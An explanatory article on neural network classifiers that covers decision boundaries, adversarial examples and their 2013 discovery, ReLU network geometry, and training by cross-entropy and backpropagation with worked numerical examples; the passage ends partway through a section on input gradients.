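# Neural network classifiers: layers, training, and why decision boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs

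## What a classifier decides, and what it means for a boundary to be close

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". It takes the input as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples whose correct class is already known. Such classifiers sort photographs, filter spam and flag malicious software. Researchers have known since 2013 that even very accurate classifiers tend to be vulnerable to carefully chosen changes, too small for a person to notice, that can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Geometrically, the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to another, lies very close to ordinary inputs.

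### Inputs, classes and data

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has one brightness value in a greyscale image and three in a colour image, for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), the slides of a Stanford course, describes an image as a block of whole numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that each lies between 0 and 1.

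Most of the relevant measurements come from a few public image collections. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each has 150,528 numbers.

The input space is the set of all possible lists of numbers of a given length. Just as latitude and longitude fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in the input space of CIFAR-10. Distances in this space follow the same formula as distances on paper, even though nobody can picture 3,072 directions.

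Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes don't overlap, so each image has exactly one right answer. "Automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. Researchers use 50,000 of the images as the training set, on which they adjust the weights, and the other 10,000 as the test set, which plays no part in training. A program that only memorised its training images would score perfectly on them, so researchers usually use test accuracy, the share of test images a classifier gets right, to measure whether it has learned anything that carries over to new images.

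It carries over only to typical inputs, though, meaning those drawn in the same way as the training data. For CIFAR-10, a typical input is another small photograph of one of the ten kinds of thing. Such inputs take up a tiny part of the input space. Picking 3,072 numbers at random produces coloured static, and the classifier will still assign it to one of the ten classes because those are its only possible outputs.

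### Regions, boundaries and distance

A classifier assigns a class to every point in the input space, so it divides the whole space into decision regions. The region for "cat" contains all the points where "cat" has the highest score, whether those points are photographs or static. According to Princeton's introductory web page *Decision Boundaries*, a region is often a single piece but can consist of pieces that do not touch.

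Between the regions runs the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes *i* and *j* as the set of inputs *x* for which

*f<sub>i</sub>(x) = f<sub>j</sub>(x)*,

where *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the score of class *i*. (A tie affects the output only where no third class scores higher still.) They point out that the boundaries alone describe a classifier completely, in the sense that anyone who knows where they run, and which class lies on each side, knows how the classifier will treat every possible input.

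Suppose each input consists of two numbers, so it can be drawn as a dot on a square. Red dots cluster at a horizontal position of about 0.2 and blue dots at about 0.8, with an empty strip in between, and training has produced a vertical boundary at 0.25. A red dot at (0.2, 0.9) reaches the boundary if it moves right by 0.05, and moving it any further right changes the output to "blue". Moving the dot down from 0.9 to 0.1 is a change sixteen times as large, but the output stays "red" because the dot moves parallel to the boundary.

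The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change, in any direction, that brings it to the decision boundary. Here it is 0.05. An input can be far from the boundary in nearly every direction and still have a small boundary distance if the boundary is close in just one direction. The boundary of a real network has no formula simple enough to solve for the nearest point, so finding that point takes a search or an approximation.

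An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The original input's boundary distance determines how small that alteration can be. If a correctly classified image has a boundary distance of 0.5, adversarial inputs exist at distances just over 0.5 from it, and none exist closer.

The sheet of paper also shows why a classifier can have high accuracy even when boundary distances are short. Moving the boundary from 0.25 to 0.5, the middle of the empty strip, raises the red dot's boundary distance from 0.05 to 0.3. The accuracy stays the same because every dot is on the correct side in both cases. Test accuracy measures only how many inputs are on the correct side of the boundary, not how far they are from it.

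Describing each input with two numbers is a great simplification, and flat drawings of real networks can be misleading. Researchers often make them by projecting the high-dimensional space onto a plane, and Paiton and colleagues warn that this can place quite different inputs on the same spot and distort the distances between them. A drawing may show a wide gap between a photograph and the boundary when the real gap is tiny.

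### Two ways to size a change

Researchers mostly use one of two measures to say how "small" a change to an input is. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many numbers as the input has. The L-infinity length is the largest change to any single number.

Take a CIFAR-10 image and change all of its 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which is eight steps on the original scale from 0 to 255. No number has moved by more than 8/255, so the L-infinity length is about 0.031. The L2 length is larger, because 3,072 small changes add up:

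√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the average squared distance between two images of uniform random noise as the number of input values divided by six, which is 512 for CIFAR-10. The typical L2 distance between two such images is therefore about 22.6, thirteen times the length of the change above.

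The two lengths can rank the same changes in opposite order. Changing one number in the image from 0 to 1, so that one pixel goes from no red to full red, has length 1 by either definition. In L2 this is shorter than the change of 8/255 to every number (1 against 1.74), but in L-infinity it is about 32 times as long. A boundary distance therefore means little unless the reader knows which length it uses. In L2 it also helps to know the size of the input, since a change of 8/255 to every number has length 0.88 on an MNIST digit and 12.2 on an ImageNet photograph.

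An L-infinity limit of 8/255 is the most common choice for CIFAR-10, and people often cannot see changes within it. Both lengths only roughly measure what people notice. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. The shifted copy looks unchanged, while the covered one looks clearly different. A short distance to the boundary is therefore good evidence that a barely visible change can flip the output. A long distance is weaker evidence of safety, because a harmless-looking change such as a one-pixel shift can be very long by both measures and may still cross the boundary.

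### The discovery of 2013

People who attack classifiers for profit found the problem before image researchers did. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), work on the security of machine learning goes back to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. Those filters were linear (roughly, they added up a weight for each word), and researchers showed that a limited number of well-chosen edits could get a spam message past them.

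Battista Biggio and colleagues extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, in a 2013 conference paper. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), the later online copy of that paper, explains that the attack calculates how quickly the classifier's score changes with each input number. It then takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and stops at a fixed limit on the total change. In their demonstration on MNIST, a linear classifier classified an altered "3" as a "7", though the image only weakly resembled a 7.

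Biggio and colleagues also attacked a more practical target, software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content can break such a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks were much harder to evade with the plain version of the attack, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to regions where the score hardly changes, leaving the search no slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled each file towards the legitimate ones, the attack began to work on the networks as well. Much of the networks' apparent strength had come from the weakness of the search, which can also make a decision boundary seem farther away than it is.

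The changes in these experiments were limited in size but did not have to be invisible. In December of the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported changes that people could not perceive. The team took ordinary test images and some of the best image-recognition networks of the time, and used an optimisation procedure to look for small changes that made the prediction error as large as possible. With the changes they found, they could alter the prediction more or less at will, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". The same altered image often fooled a second network trained on a different part of the data, so separately trained networks must share whatever places the boundary so close to ordinary images.

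A network that classifies thousands of unseen photographs correctly must have learned something about what cats and trucks look like, yet a change too small to see can switch its output from cat to truck. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The median test accuracy was 95.8%, but a small computed change flipped the output for about 90% of the test images. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images, up to five times as large in L2 norm as the computed one, and only 2.6% of the images had their output flipped by any of them. Someone who tested these networks on new photographs, even with a good deal of random noise added, would have found little wrong with them.

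The problem persists in 2026. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of test images correctly, but none once an attacker may change each number in the image by up to 8/255. Special training moves the boundary farther from the images, but they judge that networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision". In November 2026 Paiton and colleagues again found the boundary close to ordinary test images, in two networks that differ in design and accuracy.

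## Build the network: layers, activations and class scores

A neural network computes its class scores by passing the input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list, which becomes the input of the next layer. Every number in the new list comes from one unit. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In most layers it then applies an activation function to the result. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write this as

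*h = σ(w · x + b)*,

where *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *w* the list of weights, *b* the bias and *σ* the activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The layers between the input and the final scores are hidden layers, and their units are hidden units.

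### One input, step by step

A network with two input numbers, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work by hand. Its hidden units compute

*h<sub>1</sub>* = ReLU(*x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>*) and *h<sub>2</sub>* = ReLU(*x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>*).

The last layer has no activation function. It produces one raw score per class, known as a logit:

*A* = *h<sub>1</sub>* − *h<sub>2</sub>* + 1 and *B* = *h<sub>2</sub>*.

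The network has eight weights, each of them 1, −1 or 0, and four biases, of which only the 1 in *A* differs from zero. (These values keep the arithmetic easy. In a real network, training sets them.)

At the input (2, 1), the two sums are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the hidden layer outputs (3, 1). The logits are *A* = 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 and *B* = 1, so the network predicts A. The logit gap is the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is 2 here. At the input (0, −1), the sums are −1 and 1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The logits are *A* = 0 and *B* = 1, so the network predicts B with a gap of 1.

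A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. For the input (2, 1), the probability of A is

*e*<sup>3</sup> / (*e*<sup>3</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72) ≈ 0.881.

With two classes, this probability depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 2 here, so it equals 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−2</sup>). Softmax never changes which class scores highest, so it doesn't move the decision boundary. The probability is also a poor measure of the distance to that boundary. Multiplying every weight and bias in the last layer by ten would increase the gap at (2, 1) from 2 to 20 and the probability of A from 0.881 to 0.999999998, but the two logits would still be equal at the same inputs. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) make the general point in *Exact Count of Boundary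 Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* that rescaling a classifier's whole output doesn't move its boundary.

### Without an activation function, a flat boundary

Suppose the two hidden units passed on their sums unchanged. The logits would then be

*A* = (*x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>*) − (*x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>*) + 1 = 2*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 and *B* = *x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>*.

Each logit is now a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which a single layer could have computed. The same thing happens in a network of any size. If *W<sub>1</sub>* and *W<sub>2</sub>* are the tables of weights of two successive layers and *b<sub>1</sub>* and *b<sub>2</sub>* their biases, then

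*W<sub>2</sub>*(*W<sub>1</sub>x* + *b<sub>1</sub>*) + *b<sub>2</sub>* = (*W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>*)*x* + (*W<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub>* + *b<sub>2</sub>*),

which is one layer with a new table of weights and a new list of biases. A hundred layers without activation functions collapse in the same way.

A classifier of this kind, a linear classifier, can only draw a flat boundary between two classes. The logits tie where *w<sub>A</sub> · x + b<sub>A</sub>* = *w<sub>B</sub> · x + b<sub>B</sub>*, or

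(*w<sub>A</sub>* − *w<sub>B</sub>*) *· x* + (*b<sub>A</sub>* − *b<sub>B</sub>*) = 0.

This equation defines a straight line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, for more than three. For the small network without ReLU, the line is −*x<sub>1</sub>* + 3*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 = 0.

In some simple patterns, no flat boundary can separate the two classes. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, give the standard example, XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the other. A linear score *w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>* + *w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>* + *b* would have to be positive for the first class and negative for the second. The scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to *w<sub>1</sub>* + *w<sub>2</sub>* + 2*b*, which must be positive. The scores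 of (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same expression, which must now be negative, so no choice of weights works. Two hidden ReLU units are enough, because ReLU(*x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>*) + ReLU(*x<sub>2</sub>* − *x<sub>1</sub>*) equals 1 for the first pair of points and 0 for the second.

According to Huchette and colleagues, interest in neural networks faded after Minsky and Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that single-layer networks cannot represent XOR. Interest returned in the 1980s, once researchers had a practical way to train hidden layers.

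### Four regions and a bent boundary

With ReLU back in place, hidden unit *h<sub>1</sub>* of the small network is active (above zero) on one side of the diagonal *x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>* = 0, and *h<sub>2</sub>* is active on one side of the diagonal *x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>* = 0. The two diagonals cut the plane into four wedges. Within each wedge the same units stay active, so the network is a single linear function there. Researchers call such a part of the input space a linear region.

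The difference *A* − *B* equals *h<sub>1</sub>* − 2*h<sub>2</sub>* + 1. It is positive where the predicted class is A, negative where it is B, and zero on the boundary. Substituting the formulas for the active units gives the difference in each wedge.

| Wedge | Active units | *A* − *B* | Where the logits tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | *h<sub>1</sub>* and *h<sub>2</sub>* | −*x<sub>1</sub>* + 3*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 | on *x<sub>1</sub>* = 3*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 |
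| Top | *h<sub>1</sub>* only | *x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 | nowhere (always above 1) |
| Bottom | *h<sub>2</sub>* only | −2*x<sub>1</sub>* + 2*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 | on *x<sub>1</sub>* = *x<sub>2</sub>* + 0.5 |
| Left | none | 1 | nowhere |

In the right wedge, the boundary runs through (4, 1) and (1, 0) and continues down and to the left until it meets the diagonal *x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>* = 0. Setting *x<sub>1</sub>* = −*x<sub>2</sub>* in *x<sub>1</sub>* = 3*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 gives *x<sub>2</sub>* = −0.25, so they meet at (0.25, −0.25). Beyond that point, *h<sub>1</sub>* is zero and the formula for the bottom wedge applies. Its line also passes through (0.25, −0.25), so the boundary is continuous but bends there. For every unit to the right, it rises by one unit below the bend and by a third of a unit above it. The two pieces must meet because *h<sub>1</sub>* reaches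 zero at the diagonal, so the logits don't jump when it switches off.

The bend in ReLU changes how the network classifies some inputs. At (0, −0.4), the ReLU network gives logits of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so it predicts A. Without ReLU, the same weights give 0.2 and 0.4, so the prediction is B.

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that works on the hidden units' outputs rather than on the raw input. Here the logits are equal where *h<sub>1</sub>* − 2*h<sub>2</sub>* + 1 = 0, which is a straight line in the plane with axes *h<sub>1</sub>* and *h<sub>2</sub>*. The hidden layers distort the input space, so a flat boundary in their output corresponds to a bent one in the input.

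All ReLU classifiers have boundaries of this kind. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that the boundary of a two-class ReLU classifier is flat inside each linear region and continuous from one region to the next. In deeper networks, the borders of the regions also bend. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) explains that a unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat surface. A later unit's dividing surface bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's surface, because one of the numbers the later unit receives switches on or off there. The later unit's surface can also cross itself or consist of separate pieces.

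### Regions in larger networks

The number of linear regions can rise very quickly with the number of units. Huchette and colleagues give the maximum for one hidden layer of *n* units. With two inputs, it is the most pieces that *n* straight lines can cut a plane into, which is 4 for two lines, 7 for three and 211 for twenty. With at least as many inputs as units, every combination of active and inactive units can have its own region, so twenty units can produce 2<sup>20</sup> regions, or about a million.

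Nobody can list the regions of a full-size image classifier, but they can be counted along a line. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that follows a straight line through the input space and finds every point where a unit switches on or off. They applied it to three CIFAR-10 networks, along lines from an all-black image to the test images. On average, a line crossed about 2,600 linear pieces in the smallest network and 14,000 in the largest.

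Only some of these regions contain part of the decision boundary. Piwek and colleagues counted boundary pieces exactly for a network with two inputs, trained on 300 points from each of two classes. The boundary had 491 flat pieces after ordinary training and 254 after adversarial training, which uses examples altered to make the network fail. The simpler boundary was also farther from the points. They warn, though, that counting pieces ignores their lengths and how they fit together. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) reports that Humayun and colleagues observed the regions drifting away from the data points and towards the decision boundary late in training.

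### Width and depth

Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A wider layer can add more bends to the network's output. Layers that are too narrow limit a network however deep it is. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that a ReLU network with *d* inputs needs layers of at least *d* + 1 units to approximate every continuous function. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the minimum is 3,073 units.

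A deep network can compute some functions with far fewer units than a network with one hidden layer, because its layers can apply a simple function repeatedly. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction by Telgarsky that starts from a "tent", which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the input reaches 1. Two ReLU units can compute it, as 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 0.5). Feeding the output into a second tent gives two peaks, and each further tent doubles the number. Ten layers of two units each therefore produce 512 peaks, made of 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer and one input, each unit can add only one bend, so the same function needs at least 1,023 units instead of 20.

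This effect requires carefully chosen weights. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) notes that depth raises the maximum number of regions exponentially, but not the average number. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, a result cited in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020). The success of deep networks probably has other causes too. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that images, speech and language have a hierarchical structure, which successive layers can build up step by step. This is a plausible intuition, but it has not been proved.

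### Other design choices

Early networks mostly used sigmoid activation functions, S-shaped curves that level off at both ends. ReLU replaced them partly because experiments in 2010 and 2011 showed that the simpler function worked about as well. ReLU variants still in use include leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, and GELU, a smooth curve that closely follows ReLU.

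Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels. The layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. On a colour image, a 3 by 3 filter has 27 weights and one bias, so a layer with 64 filters has 1,792 adjustable numbers. On a CIFAR-10 image, that layer produces 65,536 outputs. If every output had its own weight for every input number, the layer would need about 201 million weights. Sharing weights also suits images because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Huchette and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer in which many weights are zero and many others are equal.

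A skip connection adds the input of a layer, or block of layers, to its output, so that the next layer receives *x* + *F*(*x*) instead of *F*(*x*) alone. *F* then only has to compute a correction to *x*. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that multiplies each number in *F*(*x*) by an adjustable factor, typically 0.0001 at the start. Each block therefore leaves its input almost unchanged at first, which makes deep networks more stable to train. An ordinary ReLU network can imitate a skip connection with extra units, since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*.

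Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network so that they stay within a similar range from layer to layer. Batch normalisation measures the range over a group of training examples. After training it uses fixed constants, so it adds only a multiplication and an addition, and the network keeps its linear regions. Layer normalisation measures the range within each input and divides by it, which makes the function curved. *IBNorm* (2025) reports that batch normalisation does significantly better in convolutional networks and layer normalisation does much better in attention-based networks.

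### Image classifiers that use attention

A vision transformer, an image classifier based on attention, treats a picture as a sequence of square patches, as *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) explains. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. Treating every pixel as a separate item would require too much computation, according to *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026). The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds one extra list, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image.

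Attention layers then combine information across patches. For each patch, the network computes how well it matches every other patch, and softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. The patch's new list is the weighted average of lists computed from all the patches. Ordinary layers with an activation function follow. Together, these two steps form a block, which is repeated; the medium-sized version of ViT-5 has 12 blocks. A final linear layer converts the result into one logit per class.

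The shares depend on the image, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another. A vision transformer therefore has no exact linear regions, and its decision boundary is curved rather than made of flat pieces. The definitions of logits, softmax and the decision boundary still apply, and the last layer is still a linear classifier. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) illustrates how much the earlier layers contribute. It reports 83.56% accuracy on ImageNet for a linear classifier on top of DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer whose weights were kept fixed.

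Test accuracy gives little reason to prefer either design. Wang and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million adjustable numbers, with DeiT-III-B, a vision transformer with 87 million, and both scored 83.8% on ImageNet. ViT-5, which combines several of the refinements above, reached 84.2% at the same size as DeiT-III-B.

### What a network can represent

By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1 and any tolerance above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function at every input. Cybenko proved this in 1989 for sigmoid activation functions. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that it holds for every continuous activation function except polynomials. If every unit squares its sum, for instance, the output is a quadratic function no matter how many units there are. ReLU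 is not a polynomial, so the theorem covers it.

Mukherjee and Talukdar approximate a function of a single input with a staircase. Each unit outputs 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, adding one step. If the function never changes faster than 2 per unit of input, 200 steps are enough to stay within 0.01 of it.

The theorem does not specify how large the network must be. Extending the staircase directly to many inputs divides the input space into small cells and requires on the order of one unit per cell. Ten divisions for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would make 10<sup>784</sup> cells. Some functions need far fewer units. Barron identified a class of functions for which the average squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units, whatever the number of inputs, though the constant depends on the function and can be large.

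As Piwek and colleagues stress, a classifier can match the right scores closely everywhere and still give wrong answers near the decision boundary, where a small error is enough to reverse the sign of the difference between two class scores. If the target score for A is 0.01 higher than for B at some input and the network's estimate of that difference is off by 0.02, the network may give B the higher score.

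Even so, the theorem matters for the question of why boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew the consequence that a network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around every training point and still give different outputs to different points. A linear model cannot. Suppose a red dot lies at 0.2 on a line and a blue dot at 0.8. The score

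5 ReLU(*x* − 0.4) − 5 ReLU(*x* − 0.6)

is 0 everywhere up to 0.4, climbs to 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and stays at 1 from there on. It does not change at all near either dot, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the boundary lies exactly halfway between them. A linear score that differs between the dots must slope everywhere, including at the dots themselves. In this easy case a linear classifier could still put its boundary at 0.5. For the XOR pattern it cannot even get all four points right, whereas a network with enough units can surround each of them with a zone of constant output.

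How large the network must be depends on how wide the zones are. Their radius cannot exceed half the distance between the two closest training points of different classes, or the zones would overlap. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the radius as a fraction of this limit. When the fraction is very small, the network need be no larger than it must be to fit the training points alone. For a training set with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, this guarantee covers fractions below about one ten-millionth. Wider zones require a larger network. At half the limit, the least favourable arrangement of that many points requires at least 768 units in the first hidden layer, which is not many by current standards.

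Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that for two classes and zones of up to half the limit, a ReLU network needs at most roughly as many weights as the number of training points times the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 this product is about 154 million, the same order of magnitude as the number of weights in networks that researchers train on ImageNet. The form of the network therefore does not force the boundary to lie close to the training points.

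Li, Jin and colleagues also prove that keeping the boundary away from unseen inputs can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. This holds even where a flat boundary would classify every input correctly, because such a boundary may still pass very close to some of them. If the data occupy only a *k*-dimensional surface within the input space, the size grows exponentially with *k* instead, so the network can be much smaller when *k* is small. From these results they conjecture that networks of practical size are too small to keep their boundaries away from new images. However, the proofs concern the worst possible data, and photographs may need much smaller networks.

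A network may be able to represent a decision boundary far from ordinary inputs, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the universal approximation theorem does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find a function with the desired properties. Standard training does not require a distant boundary, because it scores the network only on the unmodified training examples.

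## Train the weights by gradient descent

Training starts with random weights and improves them in small steps, often tens of thousands. In each step, the training program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

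### Cross-entropy

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

*L* = −ln *p*<sub>correct</sub>.

The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss has no upper limit. A CIFAR-10 classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and training usually starts near that value.

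At the input (2, 1), the small network from the previous section gives class A a probability of 0.881. If A is correct, the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−gap</sup>), so it depends only on the logit gap, which is 2 here.

Training minimizes cross-entropy instead of maximizing accuracy because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every decision as it was. The accuracy then stays the same, so it can't be used to tell which way to move the weights. Cross-entropy responds to every small change in the probabilities. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) proves that average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If a blurred picture is equally likely to show a dog or a fox, the best prediction is 0.5 for each. For such cases the loss is −Σ *t<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*, where *t<sub>k</sub>*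 is the target probability of class *k*. Normally the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and the loss reduces to the simpler formula.

### Backpropagation

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight and bias. The small network has twelve weights and biases, so one could estimate the gradient by changing each one slightly and running the network again. For a network with a million weights, this would take about a million runs per step. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) notes that the two take about the same amount of computation.

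Backpropagation uses the chain rule. If *y* changes three times as fast as *x*, and *z* changes twice as fast as *y*, then *z* changes six times as fast as *x*. If *x* affects *z* by several routes, we multiply the rates along each route and add the products. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back one layer at a time, reusing the rates just calculated for the layer above.

The first rates are those for the logits. With softmax and cross-entropy they take a simple form, which Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give as the predicted probabilities minus the targets. Here the probabilities are (0.881, 0.119) and the targets (1, 0), so the error signal on the logits is (−0.119, +0.119). Raising A's logit would lower the loss, and raising B's would increase it. (All figures below come from unrounded values, so some last digits look off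 by one.)

A weight's gradient is the error signal at its unit's sum multiplied by the value the weight multiplies. The hidden units output (3, 1) at this input, so A's two weights have gradients of −0.119 × 3 = −0.358 and −0.119 × 1 = −0.119. A's bias works like a weight on a constant input of 1, so its gradient is −0.119. B's three gradients are the same with the signs reversed.

The signal passes back through the weights to the hidden layer. *h<sub>1</sub>* feeds only A, with weight 1, so its signal is −0.119. *h<sub>2</sub>* feeds A with weight −1 and B with weight 1, so its signal is (−1)(−0.119) + (1)(0.119) = 0.238. Backpropagation then multiplies each signal by the slope of ReLU, which is 1 if the unit's sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Both sums are positive here, so the signals don't change. Multiplying each signal by the inputs 2 and 1 gives the gradients of the first layer's weights.

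Gradient descent then applies the update rule

*w* ← *w* − *η* × (gradient of *w*),

where *η* is the step size, which most papers call the learning rate. With *η* = 0.1, the twelve numbers change as follows.

| Unit | Number | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h<sub>1</sub>* | weight on *x<sub>1</sub>* | 1 | −0.238 | 1.024 |
| | weight on *x<sub>2</sub>* | 1 | −0.119 | 1.012 |
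| | bias | 0 | −0.119 | 0.012 |
| *h<sub>2</sub>* | weight on *x<sub>1</sub>* | 1 | 0.477 | 0.952 |
| | weight on *x<sub>2</sub>* | −1 | 0.238 | −1.024 |
| | bias | 0 | 0.238 | −0.024 |
| A | weight on *h<sub>1</sub>* | 1 | −0.358 | 1.036 |
| | weight on *h<sub>2</sub>* | −1 | −0.119 | −0.988 |
| | bias | 1 | −0.119 | 1.012 |
| B | weight on *h<sub>1</sub>* | 0 | 0.358 | −0.036 |
| | weight on *h<sub>2</sub>* | 1 | 0.119 | 0.988 |
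| | bias | 0 | 0.119 | −0.012 |

With the new weights, the hidden units output 3.072 and 0.857 at (2, 1), and the logits are 3.347 and 0.725. The gap between the logits has risen from 2 to 2.62, which raises the probability of A from 0.881 to 0.932 and lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.070. The boundary has also moved. The input (1, 0) was exactly on it before the step, and the network now assigns that input to A with a gap of 0.30.

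### Minibatches and epochs

A step that reduces the loss on one example can increase it on another. Suppose the training set also contains the input (0, −1), with B as its correct class. The step above lowers the gap for this input from 1 to 0.95. The loss to reduce is therefore the average over all training examples, and its gradient is the average of the gradients for each example.

Calculating that average exactly for CIFAR-10 means running all 50,000 training images through the network for each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random sample instead. In its purest form, the sample is a single example, so each step takes little compute but is erratic. *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* (2025) describes the common compromise, which is to average the gradients over a minibatch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and programs commonly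 reshuffle the examples before each new epoch. In *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 200 epochs with minibatches of 128 images, which comes to 391 steps per epoch and 78,200 steps in all.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The backward pass can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the small network, *x<sub>1</sub>* enters both hidden sums with weight 1, so the loss changes with *x<sub>1</sub>* at a rate of −0.119 + 0.238 = 0.119. *x<sub>2</sub>* enters them with weights 1 and −1, so its rate is −0.119 − 0.238 ≈ −0.358. The input gradient at the original weights is therefore (0.119, −0.358).

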